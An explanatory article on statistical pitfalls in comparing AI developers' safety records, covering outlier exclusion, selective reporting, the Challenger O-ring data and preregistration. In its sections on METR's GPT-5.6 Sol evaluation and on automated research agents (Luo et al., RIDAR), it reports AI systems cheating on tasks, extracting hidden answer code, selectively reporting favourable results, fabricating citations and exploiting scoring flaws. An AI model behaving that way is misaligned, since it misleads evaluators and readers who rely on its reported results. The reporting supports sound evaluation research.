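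The correction matters when an outlier is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the outlier is obvious, the analyst would probably delete the same unit in any repetition of the study, so the correction makes little difference.

Chen and Bien applied the method to 21 observations of an industrial plant, with three predictors of its efficiency. They used Cook's distance with a cutoff of 3/n, which removed two observations. The ordinary p-value for the plant's rate of operation after deletion was 0.0000077, while the corrected one was 0.345.

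The rate of operation may still have had an effect. Its p-value was 0.00006 with all 21 observations included. The corrected p-value also changed with the cutoff, from 0.004 at 4/n to 0.0003 at 2/n, although the estimated slope changed little. Chen and Bien acknowledge that their method loses power, especially when the analyst must estimate the size of the random errors from the same data. With only eight developers, it would be hard to tell whether a finding failed because there was no effect or because the test was too weak to detect one.

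Splitting the sample is not a good substitute. An analyst could look for outliers in one half and test the hypothesis in the other, but the second half might contain outliers of its own.

### When to exclude a unit

Whether to exclude an extreme value depends on why it is extreme. Karch distinguishes outliers from errors and notes that a value can be either without being the other.

If nine of H's 12 recorded incidents turn out to be duplicates, the analyst should correct the count to three and keep H in the analysis. The correlation among all eight developers then becomes −0.91. The analyst also has to check the other developers' records just as carefully, because checking only H's could leave equally serious errors in the records that support the hypothesis.

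An analyst can also reasonably exclude a company that the research question doesn't cover. For example, a study of companies that train their own models can leave out a company that only builds products on other companies' models. The criterion should concern what the company does, and the analyst should apply it to every company regardless of its incidents. A useful test is whether the analyst would have excluded the same company if its data had fitted the expected pattern. This is much easier to verify if the analyst wrote the criterion down before seeing the outcomes.

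If H's count is correct and H belongs in the study, its extreme value is relevant evidence, and the analyst should not delete it merely because it is far from the line. The analyst can instead investigate it, report the results with and without it, or use a method less sensitive to extremes.

### Robust regression

Robust methods keep every unit but limit how much any one can affect the estimate. Ordinary regression squares each residual, so a residual of 10 counts 100 times as much as a residual of 1. Huber's method replaces the square with

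ρ(e) = ½e² if |e| ≤ λ, and λ|e| − ½λ² if |e| > λ

Small residuals count as usual, while the contribution of residuals beyond the cutoff λ grows only in proportion to their size. Chen and Bien point out that the basic version is not robust enough and that newer methods such as MM-estimation do better. MM-estimation starts with a line that tolerates many outliers, then gives little or no weight to units far from it.

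The Theil–Sen method, which can be calculated by hand, takes the median of the slopes between every pair of developers. The eight invented developers form 28 pairs, and their median slope is −0.68. This is much closer to the slope without H (−0.89) than to the ordinary slope with H (−0.10). But the associated test gives a p-value of 0.40, and a confidence interval with at least 95% coverage runs from −1.2 to 1.0. The robust estimate suggests that most developers follow a downward pattern, but H still contributes to the uncertainty.

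A robust method that gave H no weight would produce nearly the same line as deleting H. Its p-value might also be nearly as small, because the standard formulas for such methods rely on large samples. An analyst who uses such a method therefore still needs to explain H.

For comparisons between two groups, Bakker and Wicherts recommend using rank tests or the Yuen–Welch test without removing outliers first. The Yuen–Welch test leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values in each group and adjusts the standard error to match. In their simulations, both kinds of test kept the false-positive rate near 5% and lost little power when there were no outliers. Groups of developers can be too small for trimming to help, since trimming 20% from each end of a group of three removes none of them.

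Robust methods describe a typical developer, so they are useful for asking whether a safety practice usually helps. A regulator concerned with total harm also needs the extreme cases. If all eight invented developers had equal use, H alone would account for 22% of the incidents.

### Cheating runs in METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Excluding observations had an unusually large effect on an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) tested the model on the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

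| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The choice also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos Preview's, which METR put at 16 hours or more. Either of the other treatments would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

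Dropping the disputed runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. This is doubtful if models cheat more often on tasks they find hard. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails once and cheats six times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 75% if the analyst drops the cheating runs. If the model would have failed all six of those runs without cheating, 30% is the correct figure, and dropping them gives a rate more than twice as high.

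Counting cheating as failure can instead underestimate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. The rule is sensible for measuring how often a model completes tasks within their limits, but it gives something closer to a lower bound on what the model could do if it stopped cheating.

Dropping the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. The scarcity of data on long tasks helps explain why the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

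Deciding which runs belong in the disputed group also requires judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and how several human reviewers then check them and rescore them if necessary. According to the same page, METR often has to restart runs because its own infrastructure fails. Replacing those runs is easier to justify, since a server failure provides no information about the model's ability, whereas cheating is something the model did.

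METR published all three figures but considers none of them a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

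## Selective reporting by analysts and developers

Selective reporting means publishing some results, measures or events and leaving out others because of what they show. It is harder to detect than deleting an outlier, because a deleted outlier was at least in a dataset that someone could check. Analysts may publish only the comparisons that gave the results they hoped for, and developers may choose which tests and incidents to disclose. A database can unintentionally have a similar effect if it records only the systems and periods in which something went wrong. In all three cases, the conclusion can be wrong even if every published number is correct.

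### One comparison out of twelve

Suppose an analyst sorts the incidents of two developers, L and M, into 12 types of harm. The developers have equal exposure, and there are six incidents of each type. All six privacy incidents involve M, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.031. The analyst reports that L has significantly fewer privacy incidents and doesn't mention the other 11 types.

If L and M are equally safe, the chance of such a one-sided split is 1 in 32 for an incident type chosen in advance. The chance of finding at least one such split among 12 types is 1 − (31/32)¹² = 32%, so the published p-value is about ten times too small. A reader cannot correct it without knowing how many comparisons the analyst ran. The corrected figure would be 15% for five comparisons and 67% for 35.

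The unpublished comparisons also help readers judge whether the developers differ overall. If L had 35 of the other 66 incidents, the totals would be 35 for L and 37 for M, and a reader who saw all 12 types would conclude that the two had about the same number.

The same bias can arise when every analyst runs only one test. If 40 teams each test a different safety practice that has no effect, about two will get a p-value below 0.05. If only those two teams publish, readers will see two successes and no failures. Registered reports prevent this selection because journals accept them before the results exist.

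Combining published studies does not remove the bias from selective reporting. Significant results from small samples exaggerate modest effects, so if only significant results are published, ten studies of eight developers each would mostly have similar results, and their average would still be far too large.

### Companies that stop reporting

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks companies to submit reports on their own practices. In 2024, 14 companies did so. For the 2025 edition, only seven of the 13 companies scored had submitted reports, so Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

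Participation fell by half in the same year that the average score dropped from 58 to 40, and some of the drop in scores may reflect the missing reports. In 2024, companies used their reports to release new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and a company that stops reporting gives up that opportunity. In 2025, the three highest scorers had all submitted reports, and none of the three lowest had.

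However, missing reports cannot explain the whole decline. Meta submitted a report in 2025 and still lost 29 points. Anthropic submitted none, yet it lost only 5 points and scored higher than OpenAI, which did submit one. The indicators and the set of companies also changed, so the data do not show how much of the decline came from companies becoming more secretive.

The average excludes the ten companies that the team contacted but did not score. If all ten had scored zero, the average for all 23 companies would be 23, and if all ten had scored 100, it would be 66. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range shows how little 13 scores can establish about 23 companies unless the missing ten resemble the rest.

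### What system cards leave out

A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Readers usually can't tell from the card what other tests the developer ran.

Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their main models' capabilities and risks, but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

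Disclosure is weaker for AI agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25. A developer may have published a card for the underlying model, but a model can behave differently once it has access to a browser or a company's files.

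A test may be missing from a developer's published results because the model did poorly, but also because the test was badly designed, its details would help attackers or nobody ran it. Outsiders would need a list of all the tests the developer planned or started to tell these cases apart.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, describes selective disclosure on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many private versions and publish only the best-scoring one. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

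Ratings contain chance variation because they depend on which visitors vote and what they ask. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the true rating. On the scale Chatbot Arena uses, model A's expected share of votes against model B is

P(A wins) = 1 / [1 + 10^(−d/400)]

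where d is A's rating minus B's. A 20-point advantage corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, but that can be enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

Some of the gain from private testing is real because versions do differ, and a developer has good reason to release the one people prefer. The operators of Chatbot Arena made this argument and disputed parts of the analysis. Several of Singh's co-authors also worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. A fresh round of votes for the chosen version would show how much of its advantage is luck, because only the real part would persist.

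Chatbot Arena measures preference, but developers can select results from safety tests in the same way. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that each comply with 5% of harmful requests, and tests each version on 200 requests. On average, a version will comply with ten. The best version will typically comply with about four, so the developer could publish a failure rate of 2% for a model whose true rate is 5%.

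### Why openness can look like danger

Because public incident counts depend partly on disclosure, a more open developer can look less safe. In an invented example, developer P has 20 incidents in a year and discloses 80% of them, while developer Q has 40 and discloses 20%. The public record then shows 16 incidents for P and 8 for Q, although Q actually had twice as many as P.

A developer that tests more thoroughly finds more problems. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, a developer that tests it 50 times has a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With 500 runs, the chance is over 99%. The developer that runs fewer tests will therefore probably report a clean record, even though its model is just as dangerous.

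The transparency index gives companies credit for disclosing security incidents and misuse. The same disclosure can therefore raise both a company's transparency score and its incident count. If all developers were equally safe but disclosed different shares of their incidents, those with higher transparency scores would tend to have more recorded incidents. An analyst could easily conclude that transparency does not help, or even does harm.

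Developers have a reason to stop disclosing incidents if customers and regulators treat every disclosure as a sign of poor safety. A fairer comparison of developers would require the same reporting rules for all of them, or an outside body that runs the same tests on all their models.

### The missing flights in the Challenger data

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints, but they seal poorly in the cold. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

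On the evening before the Challenger launch, staff of NASA and of Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, discussed the cold by telephone for three hours. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that managers had compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring distress, which the commission defined as erosion, hot gas blowing past the ring or excessive heating.

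Seven earlier flights had shown distress in these joints, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F. The coldest flight had three affected rings, the warmest had two, and the other five had one each. Across the seven flights, the correlation between temperature and the number of affected rings is −0.26, with a p-value of 0.57. The managers could reasonably see no clear pattern in these flights.

The flights without distress change the picture.

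| Joint temperature | Flights with distress | Flights without distress |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

With all 23 flights included, the correlation is −0.56. A Montana State University teaching page reports a p-value of 0.005 for the corresponding straight-line fit. All 16 flights without damage had taken place in warmer weather, which was the evidence that cold mattered, but they seemed uninformative because nothing had gone wrong on them.

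In *Challenger*, Cherry asks whether people would have read the incomplete plot correctly if the warmest of the seven flights had one affected ring instead of two. The correlation among the seven would then have been −0.58, which is still not significant, but that one ring accounts for much of the difference between a visible trend and no apparent trend.

The counts also depend on choices about what to include. The Commission gives three cases of distress in 20 warmer flights, rather than 19, because it counted 24 earlier flights. The extra flight, which it counted as having no distress, appears to be the one whose rocket motors NASA lost at sea, so nobody could inspect their O-rings. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* also notes that two textbooks give different damage figures, apparently because they count slightly different things.

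Sources disagree about who was to blame for the incomplete comparison. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, faulted the Thiokol engineers for preparing 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* replies that the engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures but did not have them. The engineers had recommended against launching below 53°F, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

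### How much the full data could show

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalyzed the 23 flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, it predicts whether a flight has any distressed ring:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·t

Here p is the probability of distress and t is the temperature. Fitting the model to the 23 flights gives a = 15.04 and b = −0.232. The predicted chance of distress is 23% at 70°F, 75% at 60°F and over 99% at 31°F.

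Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, so distress in one O-ring did not normally destroy a shuttle. Dalal and colleagues also estimated the risk of catastrophic joint failure, which they put at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Postponing the launch until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut the estimated risk by a factor of six or more.

Michael Lavine objected to extrapolating so far beyond the observed temperatures, and the exchange continued in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991). The coldest flight in the data was at 53°F, 22 degrees warmer than the planned launch. The data cannot show whether the curve keeps its shape below 53°F, and two equations that fit equally well above that temperature can disagree at 31°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz,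 2008) also calls this an "enormous extrapolation".

Later analyses show how much the estimated chance of O-ring failure depends on assumptions. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) uses Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, or what the analyst believed beforehand. With a prior that favours no particular value, the estimate at 31°F is 98.8%. With a prior equivalent to ten imaginary launches at 31°F, eight of them with a failure, it is 87.3%, with a 95% range of 62% to 99%.

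*A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) combines 24 models that use different equations and predictors, and cites a range of 0.33 to 1 for the probability of O-ring failure. Differences between the models account for about 29% of the total variance (0.0135 of 0.0473). An analyst who picked one model and reported only its uncertainty would omit this variance.

A rough estimate was enough for the decision. All four flights at 63°F or below had distress, which gives an exact 95% interval for the true rate of 40% to 100%. If O-rings do not seal better as they get colder, the lower limit also applies at 31°F, without extrapolating a curve. The 63°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the data, so the interval is somewhat less reliable than its 95% level implies. Lavine's objection is weak as an argument for launching because the lack of data at 31°F was itself a reason not to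 launch.

AI incident databases record incidents, so they leave out models that had none. Suppose developers release 30 models, ten after less than two weeks of outside testing and 20 after longer testing. Eight of the first ten and four of the other 20 later have serious incidents, with an average of 1.5 incidents per affected model in both groups. An analyst who looks only at affected models will find no difference in the average number of incidents. When all 30 models are included, the share with serious incidents is 80% after the shorter testing and 20% after the longer testing.

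Analysts need a list of all releases, including those with no recorded incident. They also need to know whether anyone looked for incidents, since a model that nobody monitored could have had incidents that went unrecorded. UK AISI counted both clean and affected runs in its cybersecurity test, which made it possible to compare rates between models.

### AI systems that select their own results

AI systems now run experiments and write papers about them. They can try hundreds of analyses in the time a person needs for one, so selective reporting takes little effort and is hard for readers to notice.

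In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented the task, in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that it could not have been in either system's training data. Machine-learning researchers normally train a program on one part of their data, choose between versions using a second (validation) part, and use a third (test) part only for a final check.

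When choosing which experiments to report, both systems favoured those with strong test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak. This is the same error as publishing the best of 27 model versions. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems trained on the test data or deliberately picked flattering measures. But both systems sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper.

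Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether papers came from flawed research. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. Reviewers who read only a finished paper are therefore likely to miss selective reporting. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the full logs.

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and a wider range of misconduct. The team collected 300 complete research runs from six combinations of AI model and agent software on 50 tasks. Their automated detector reported 3,964 violations, an average of 13 per run, with at least one in 299 of the runs. Misreporting the work or exaggerating its contribution made up 57.6% of the violations. Others included fabricated citations and exploiting flaws in the scoring.

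To check the detector, 17 AI researchers labelled violations in 60 other runs. About 87% of the detector's findings matched a violation the researchers had marked, and it found 83% of the marked violations. If the same precision holds for the 300 runs, about 1.7 of the 13 findings per run are false. False alarms at that rate would put at least one finding in about 82% of runs even if every run were clean. The average of 13 findings per run is therefore stronger evidence of a widespread problem than the fact that 299 of the 300 runs had at least one.

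The experiments also gave the agents unusual opportunities to break rules. To observe violations, Siow and colleagues stated time limits without enforcing them and left the held-out test files where the agents could access them. The violation rates may therefore be lower in a better-secured setting.

Siow and colleagues next had a monitor give agents feedback while they worked. Across 60 matched pairs of runs, the average number of violations remaining per run fell from 14.9 to 9.4. The monitor and the detector that scored the outcome used the same underlying model and audit rules, so some of the improvement may come from agents learning to satisfy that check.

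### A trial that led with its null result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows how to report a disappointing primary result alongside a more interesting secondary one. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a biology laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together modelled the steps needed to produce a virus from genetic material.

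The primary outcome was completing the core workflow, which 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group did. Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference, although a large effect in either direction would have attracted more attention.

Those percentages correspond to four of 77 people and five of 76. The approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. This range includes both a large benefit and a large disadvantage, so the trial did not show that language models made no difference.

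The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but this was not statistically significant either. Reporting only the cell culture result would have given readers a very different impression of the trial.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They labelled the estimate post hoc and gave a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The estimate is a reasonable basis for a new trial, especially because the models date from mid-2025, but it does not replace the null primary result.

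*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. With five independent tasks and no real effects, that threshold would produce at least one false positive about 2.5% of the time, compared with 23% at the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold would also miss more real effects, and in a safety trial a missed effect could mean underestimating a danger. Reporting all five tasks lets readers weigh both kinds of error.

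## Fixing the analysis in advance

Publishing every test shows readers how many comparisons an analyst ran, but not whether the analyst would have counted incidents or excluded developers differently if the data had come out another way. Preregistration can show this. Researchers post a dated public record of their hypotheses, exclusion rules and planned analysis before they know the outcome, and readers can later compare it with the published paper. ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of medical trials, opened in 2000, and Vaccaro reports that it now holds over half a million entries.

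### What a plan has to settle

A plan constrains an analyst only if it rules out alternative analyses. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a demanding standard under which a plan must describe every step from hypothesis to final report, allow only one reading of each step and exclude any further steps. The plan "We will test whether safer developers have fewer incidents" meets none of these conditions, because it doesn't specify the model or which of the 64 or more ways of counting incidents to use.

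With a dozen developers or fewer, a plan should fix the unit of analysis, the outcome, the exposure measure, the exclusion rule, one primary specification and the result that would count against the claim. Without that last item, analysts can treat any result as either support or bad luck, because they can always attribute a nonsignificant finding to the small sample.

An analyst could post a short plan like the following for the invented developers A to H in December 2026, before any of the incidents it covers occur.

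| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Developers with higher safety scores have far fewer incidents (a true correlation of −0.7 or stronger) |
| Unit of analysis | The developer, eight in all |
| Predictor | Overall safety score in the last index edition before December 2026 |
| Outcome | Incidents that caused harm, began in 2027 and appear in one named database by 30 June 2028 |
| Exposure | Messages handled in 2027 |
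| Exclusions | Only a developer with no model in use during 2027; none because of its incident rate |
| Primary specification | Spearman correlation between score and incidents per message, no controls, one-sided permutation test at 5% |
| Supports the claim | A correlation of −0.64 or lower |
| Counts against the claim | A correlation of zero or higher |
| Inconclusive | Anything in between |
| Other analyses | The analyst labels them exploratory |

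Using ranks limits the influence of a developer with extreme values, so the plan needs no outlier rule. Of the 40,320 ways to order eight incident rates, about 4.8% give a Spearman correlation of −0.64 or lower. A result of zero or higher would occur only about 4% of the time if the true correlation were −0.7, but about a quarter of the time if it were −0.3, so it would be evidence against a strong relationship but not a modest one.

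Writing the plan also lets the analyst find out before a wait of more than a year that the study would support the claim only about half the time, even if the true correlation were −0.7. If the 2027 data matched the invented table, the Spearman correlation would be −0.26, and the analyst would have to include H and report an inconclusive result.

### Setting the error threshold from its costs

The 5% threshold in this plan is a convention. When a decision depends on the result, the analyst can instead choose a threshold by comparing the harm from a false alarm (acting against a safe developer) with the harm from false reassurance (leaving a dangerous one alone).

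Suppose a regulator decides each year whether to investigate a developer, based on its number of serious incidents. At a given level of use, a safe developer averages two a year and a dangerous one averages six. A false alarm costs $1 million and false reassurance leads to $10 million of harm. The regulator believes that one developer in five is dangerous. The expected cost per developer is then

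cost = 0.8 × α × $1 million + 0.2 × β × $10 million

where α is the chance of investigating a safe developer and β the chance of not investigating a dangerous one. The Poisson distribution gives both.

| Investigate at | False alarms (α) | False reassurance (β) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more incidents | 59% | 2% | $0.51 million |
| 3 or more | 32% | 6% | $0.38 million |
| 4 or more | 14% | 15% | $0.42 million |
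| 5 or more | 5.3% | 29% | $0.61 million |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 45% | $0.90 million |

A threshold of three incidents costs least, even though the regulator would investigate about a third of safe developers. Keeping false alarms below 5% would require a threshold of six incidents, which would miss 45% of dangerous developers and cost more than twice as much. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005, under which the regulator would wait for seven incidents and miss 61% of dangerous developers. That recommendation is for research in a young field, where a false positive can set a bad precedent for later studies.

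The best threshold depends on guesses, such as what share of developers are dangerous. If only one in ten were, the best threshold would be four. The regulator should publish its assumptions along with the rule before the year begins. Otherwise, a company that has just had four incidents will have an incentive to argue for a threshold of five.

### Registered reports

A registered report goes further than a preregistration because a journal reviews the question, methods and analysis plan, and provisionally accepts the paper, before the researchers carry out the study. The journal cannot then reject the paper for a null result, so the researchers have less reason to hunt for a significant one.

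In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary studies but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the lower rate in registered reports. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so bias may not account for the whole gap of 52 percentage points.

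For comparisons of AI developers, early review could be as valuable as guaranteed publication. While there is still time to change the design, a reviewer could point out that a comparison of two developers with six others cannot reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05. But the format does not cover company reports and news articles, where many claims about developers' safety appear.

### When the data are already public

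Safety scores and past incidents are public, so an analyst may know roughly what a test will show before writing the analysis plan. Anyone who follows the field knows which companies score highest on the Future of Life Institute's index and which had serious incidents this year. A plan for existing data can still prevent later changes to the analysis, but it cannot show that the analyst was unaware of the results when writing it.

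Researchers who combine published studies face the same problem, but Vaccaro notes that they now widely use a registry called PROSPERO. An analyst of AI incidents can make such a plan more credible by listing the scores and incident records they have already examined and stating whether they have compared the two.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) wrote the analysis plan for *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* after collecting their data from economics articles but, they say, before cleaning or analyzing it. In the plan, they predicted a sample of more than 400 articles, and the final sample had 314. That shortfall is consistent with their account but does not prove it. Because they could not prove when they began the analysis, they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory.

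The most convincing remedy is to wait for new data, as the plan for developers A to H does. This takes time, especially because databases record many harms months after they begin. The analyst also has to decide in advance what to do if the new data are inadequate. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans with rules for this. For example, an analyst could commit to extending the period by six months if the database lists a developer for fewer than 40 incidents, and check only that total before deciding whether to extend it.

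A new year of incident data still comes from the same developers, so an accidental correlation can persist. Suppose an analyst searches 35 useless safety indicators and finds one with a correlation of −0.79 with this year's incident rates. If developers' incident rates have a correlation of 0.9 between years, the indicator will typically show a correlation of about 0.9 × −0.79 = −0.71 next year. With eight developers, that is just enough for a two-sided p-value of 0.05. Testing on new incidents helps rule out luck that lasts one year, but ruling out an accidental match with lasting differences between companies requires data from new developers.

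An analyst who waits for the next edition of an index also risks the index changing, as the Future of Life Institute's did between its last two editions. A plan that relies on a future edition should specify which indicators the analyst will use and what the analyst will do if the publisher drops them.

Masking company names can help when waiting is impractical. A colleague replaces the names with codes, and the analyst then merges duplicates and decides on exclusions without knowing which company each decision affects. The filings study's prewritten codebook would make this easier because it states how to handle many cases. Masking stops an analyst from favouring a company, but removing outliers can still cause false positives, even under a blind rule.

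AI incidents are hard to mask because their details identify companies. Only a few companies, for example, have a chatbot inside a social network. Brodeur and colleagues had a similar problem when they selected results from each article. They didn't know whether its authors had registered the study in time to count as preregistered, but in most cases they knew a registration existed because the article mentioned it. The colleague could also shuffle the incident rates among the codes until the analyst has made every decision. With eight developers, however, an analyst who remembers the highest rate will recognize it.

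**Splitting the data** means exploring one part and testing the hypothesis on the other. Eight developers are too few for this, because only a near-perfect correlation among the four in the second half would be significant. Splitting thousands of incidents instead doesn't solve the problem, because both halves describe the same companies, so a chance correlation in one half will probably appear in the other. Splitting incidents is more useful for testing labelling rules, where the incident is the unit of analysis.

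### Preregistering for the next language model

New data arrive much faster when a study measures something with a language model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) uses this to prevent p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. Researchers first use current models to settle their prompt, model settings and statistical test. They register these choices, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the registered analysis on the first qualifying model released. They can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register.

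The rule for including new models has to let an outsider decide whether any given model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the eligible model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable answers. Otherwise, a researcher could reject each new release until one gave the result they wanted.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models from four companies and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In the first task, models judged whether each of 100 scientific reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. The researchers presumed that none were, because the reviews predate widely available language models, and counted a false result when a model flagged 3% or more. In the second task, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about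 half the time, so the researchers counted a false result when a model chose it in 53% or more of the pairs.

| Task | False results | Gone with the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58% to 84% |

Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own test on 25 March 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.20 became the first eligible release six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had given false results on the previous model gave none on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that success rate runs from 42% to almost 100%.

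The food-diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model guessing at random would score at least 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of false results would disappear with the next model even if prompts made no difference. The models were not guessing at random, so the comparison is rough, but 69% is close to the observed 73%. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 100 pairs would require a score of 59%, and only two results reached it, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

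The argument for committing in advance does not depend on those percentages. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one combination, so a researcher who waited for a newer model without committing to an analysis could search again and find one. In the food-diary task, Thomas and colleagues also added real effects of known size. The next model detected them about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model, which suggests the protocol does not hide real findings. The median wait was only about ten days.

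An analyst could use this protocol when a language model labels AI incidents. It would keep the analyst from tuning the prompt to one model's quirks, but the incidents would still be old ones that the analyst may already have seen. If the analyst knows that counting distress as serious harm makes a rival look worse, a prompt containing that definition will probably make the rival look worse whichever model does the labeling. The protocol therefore needs a definition of harm that the analyst chose without knowing how it would affect the ranking.

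Vaccaro's guidance covers experiments in which AI models are the subjects. Researchers using her template must specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the limits on retries and how they will treat refused or malformed answers. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to test several models, they must name them all and report every result.

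Vaccaro also answers the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment takes seconds and costs almost nothing. In her view, low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else limits how many versions a researcher tries. A dishonest researcher could still run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Her template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, which makes lying riskier but not impossible. Researchers can rule out this kind of cheating by registering the experiment before the model it will test is released.

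### Evidence on whether preregistration works

Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyze it. Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Of the 83 preregistered articles, only 44 had a separate analysis plan.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking by comparing how many results fell just above and just below the significance threshold. If researchers adjust their analyses until they get a significant result, too many results will fall just on the significant side. Preregistration alone made little difference. The share of these borderline results that were significant was about 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.45). Among preregistered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in those with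 an analysis plan than in those without one.

The difference suggests that detail matters more than registration itself, but the evidence is tentative. Brodeur and colleagues had not included this comparison in their own plan. The difference did not appear at the 10% significance threshold, and trials with analysis plans did not differ significantly from trials with no preregistration. Researchers who write detailed plans may also be more careful in other ways, so requiring plans from everyone might achieve less than the difference suggests.

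Some registrations were also too vague or incomplete to restrict the analysis much. About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that were not in the registration. A registration that listed only "AI safety" as its outcome would likewise let an analyst of developers choose the measure after seeing the data.

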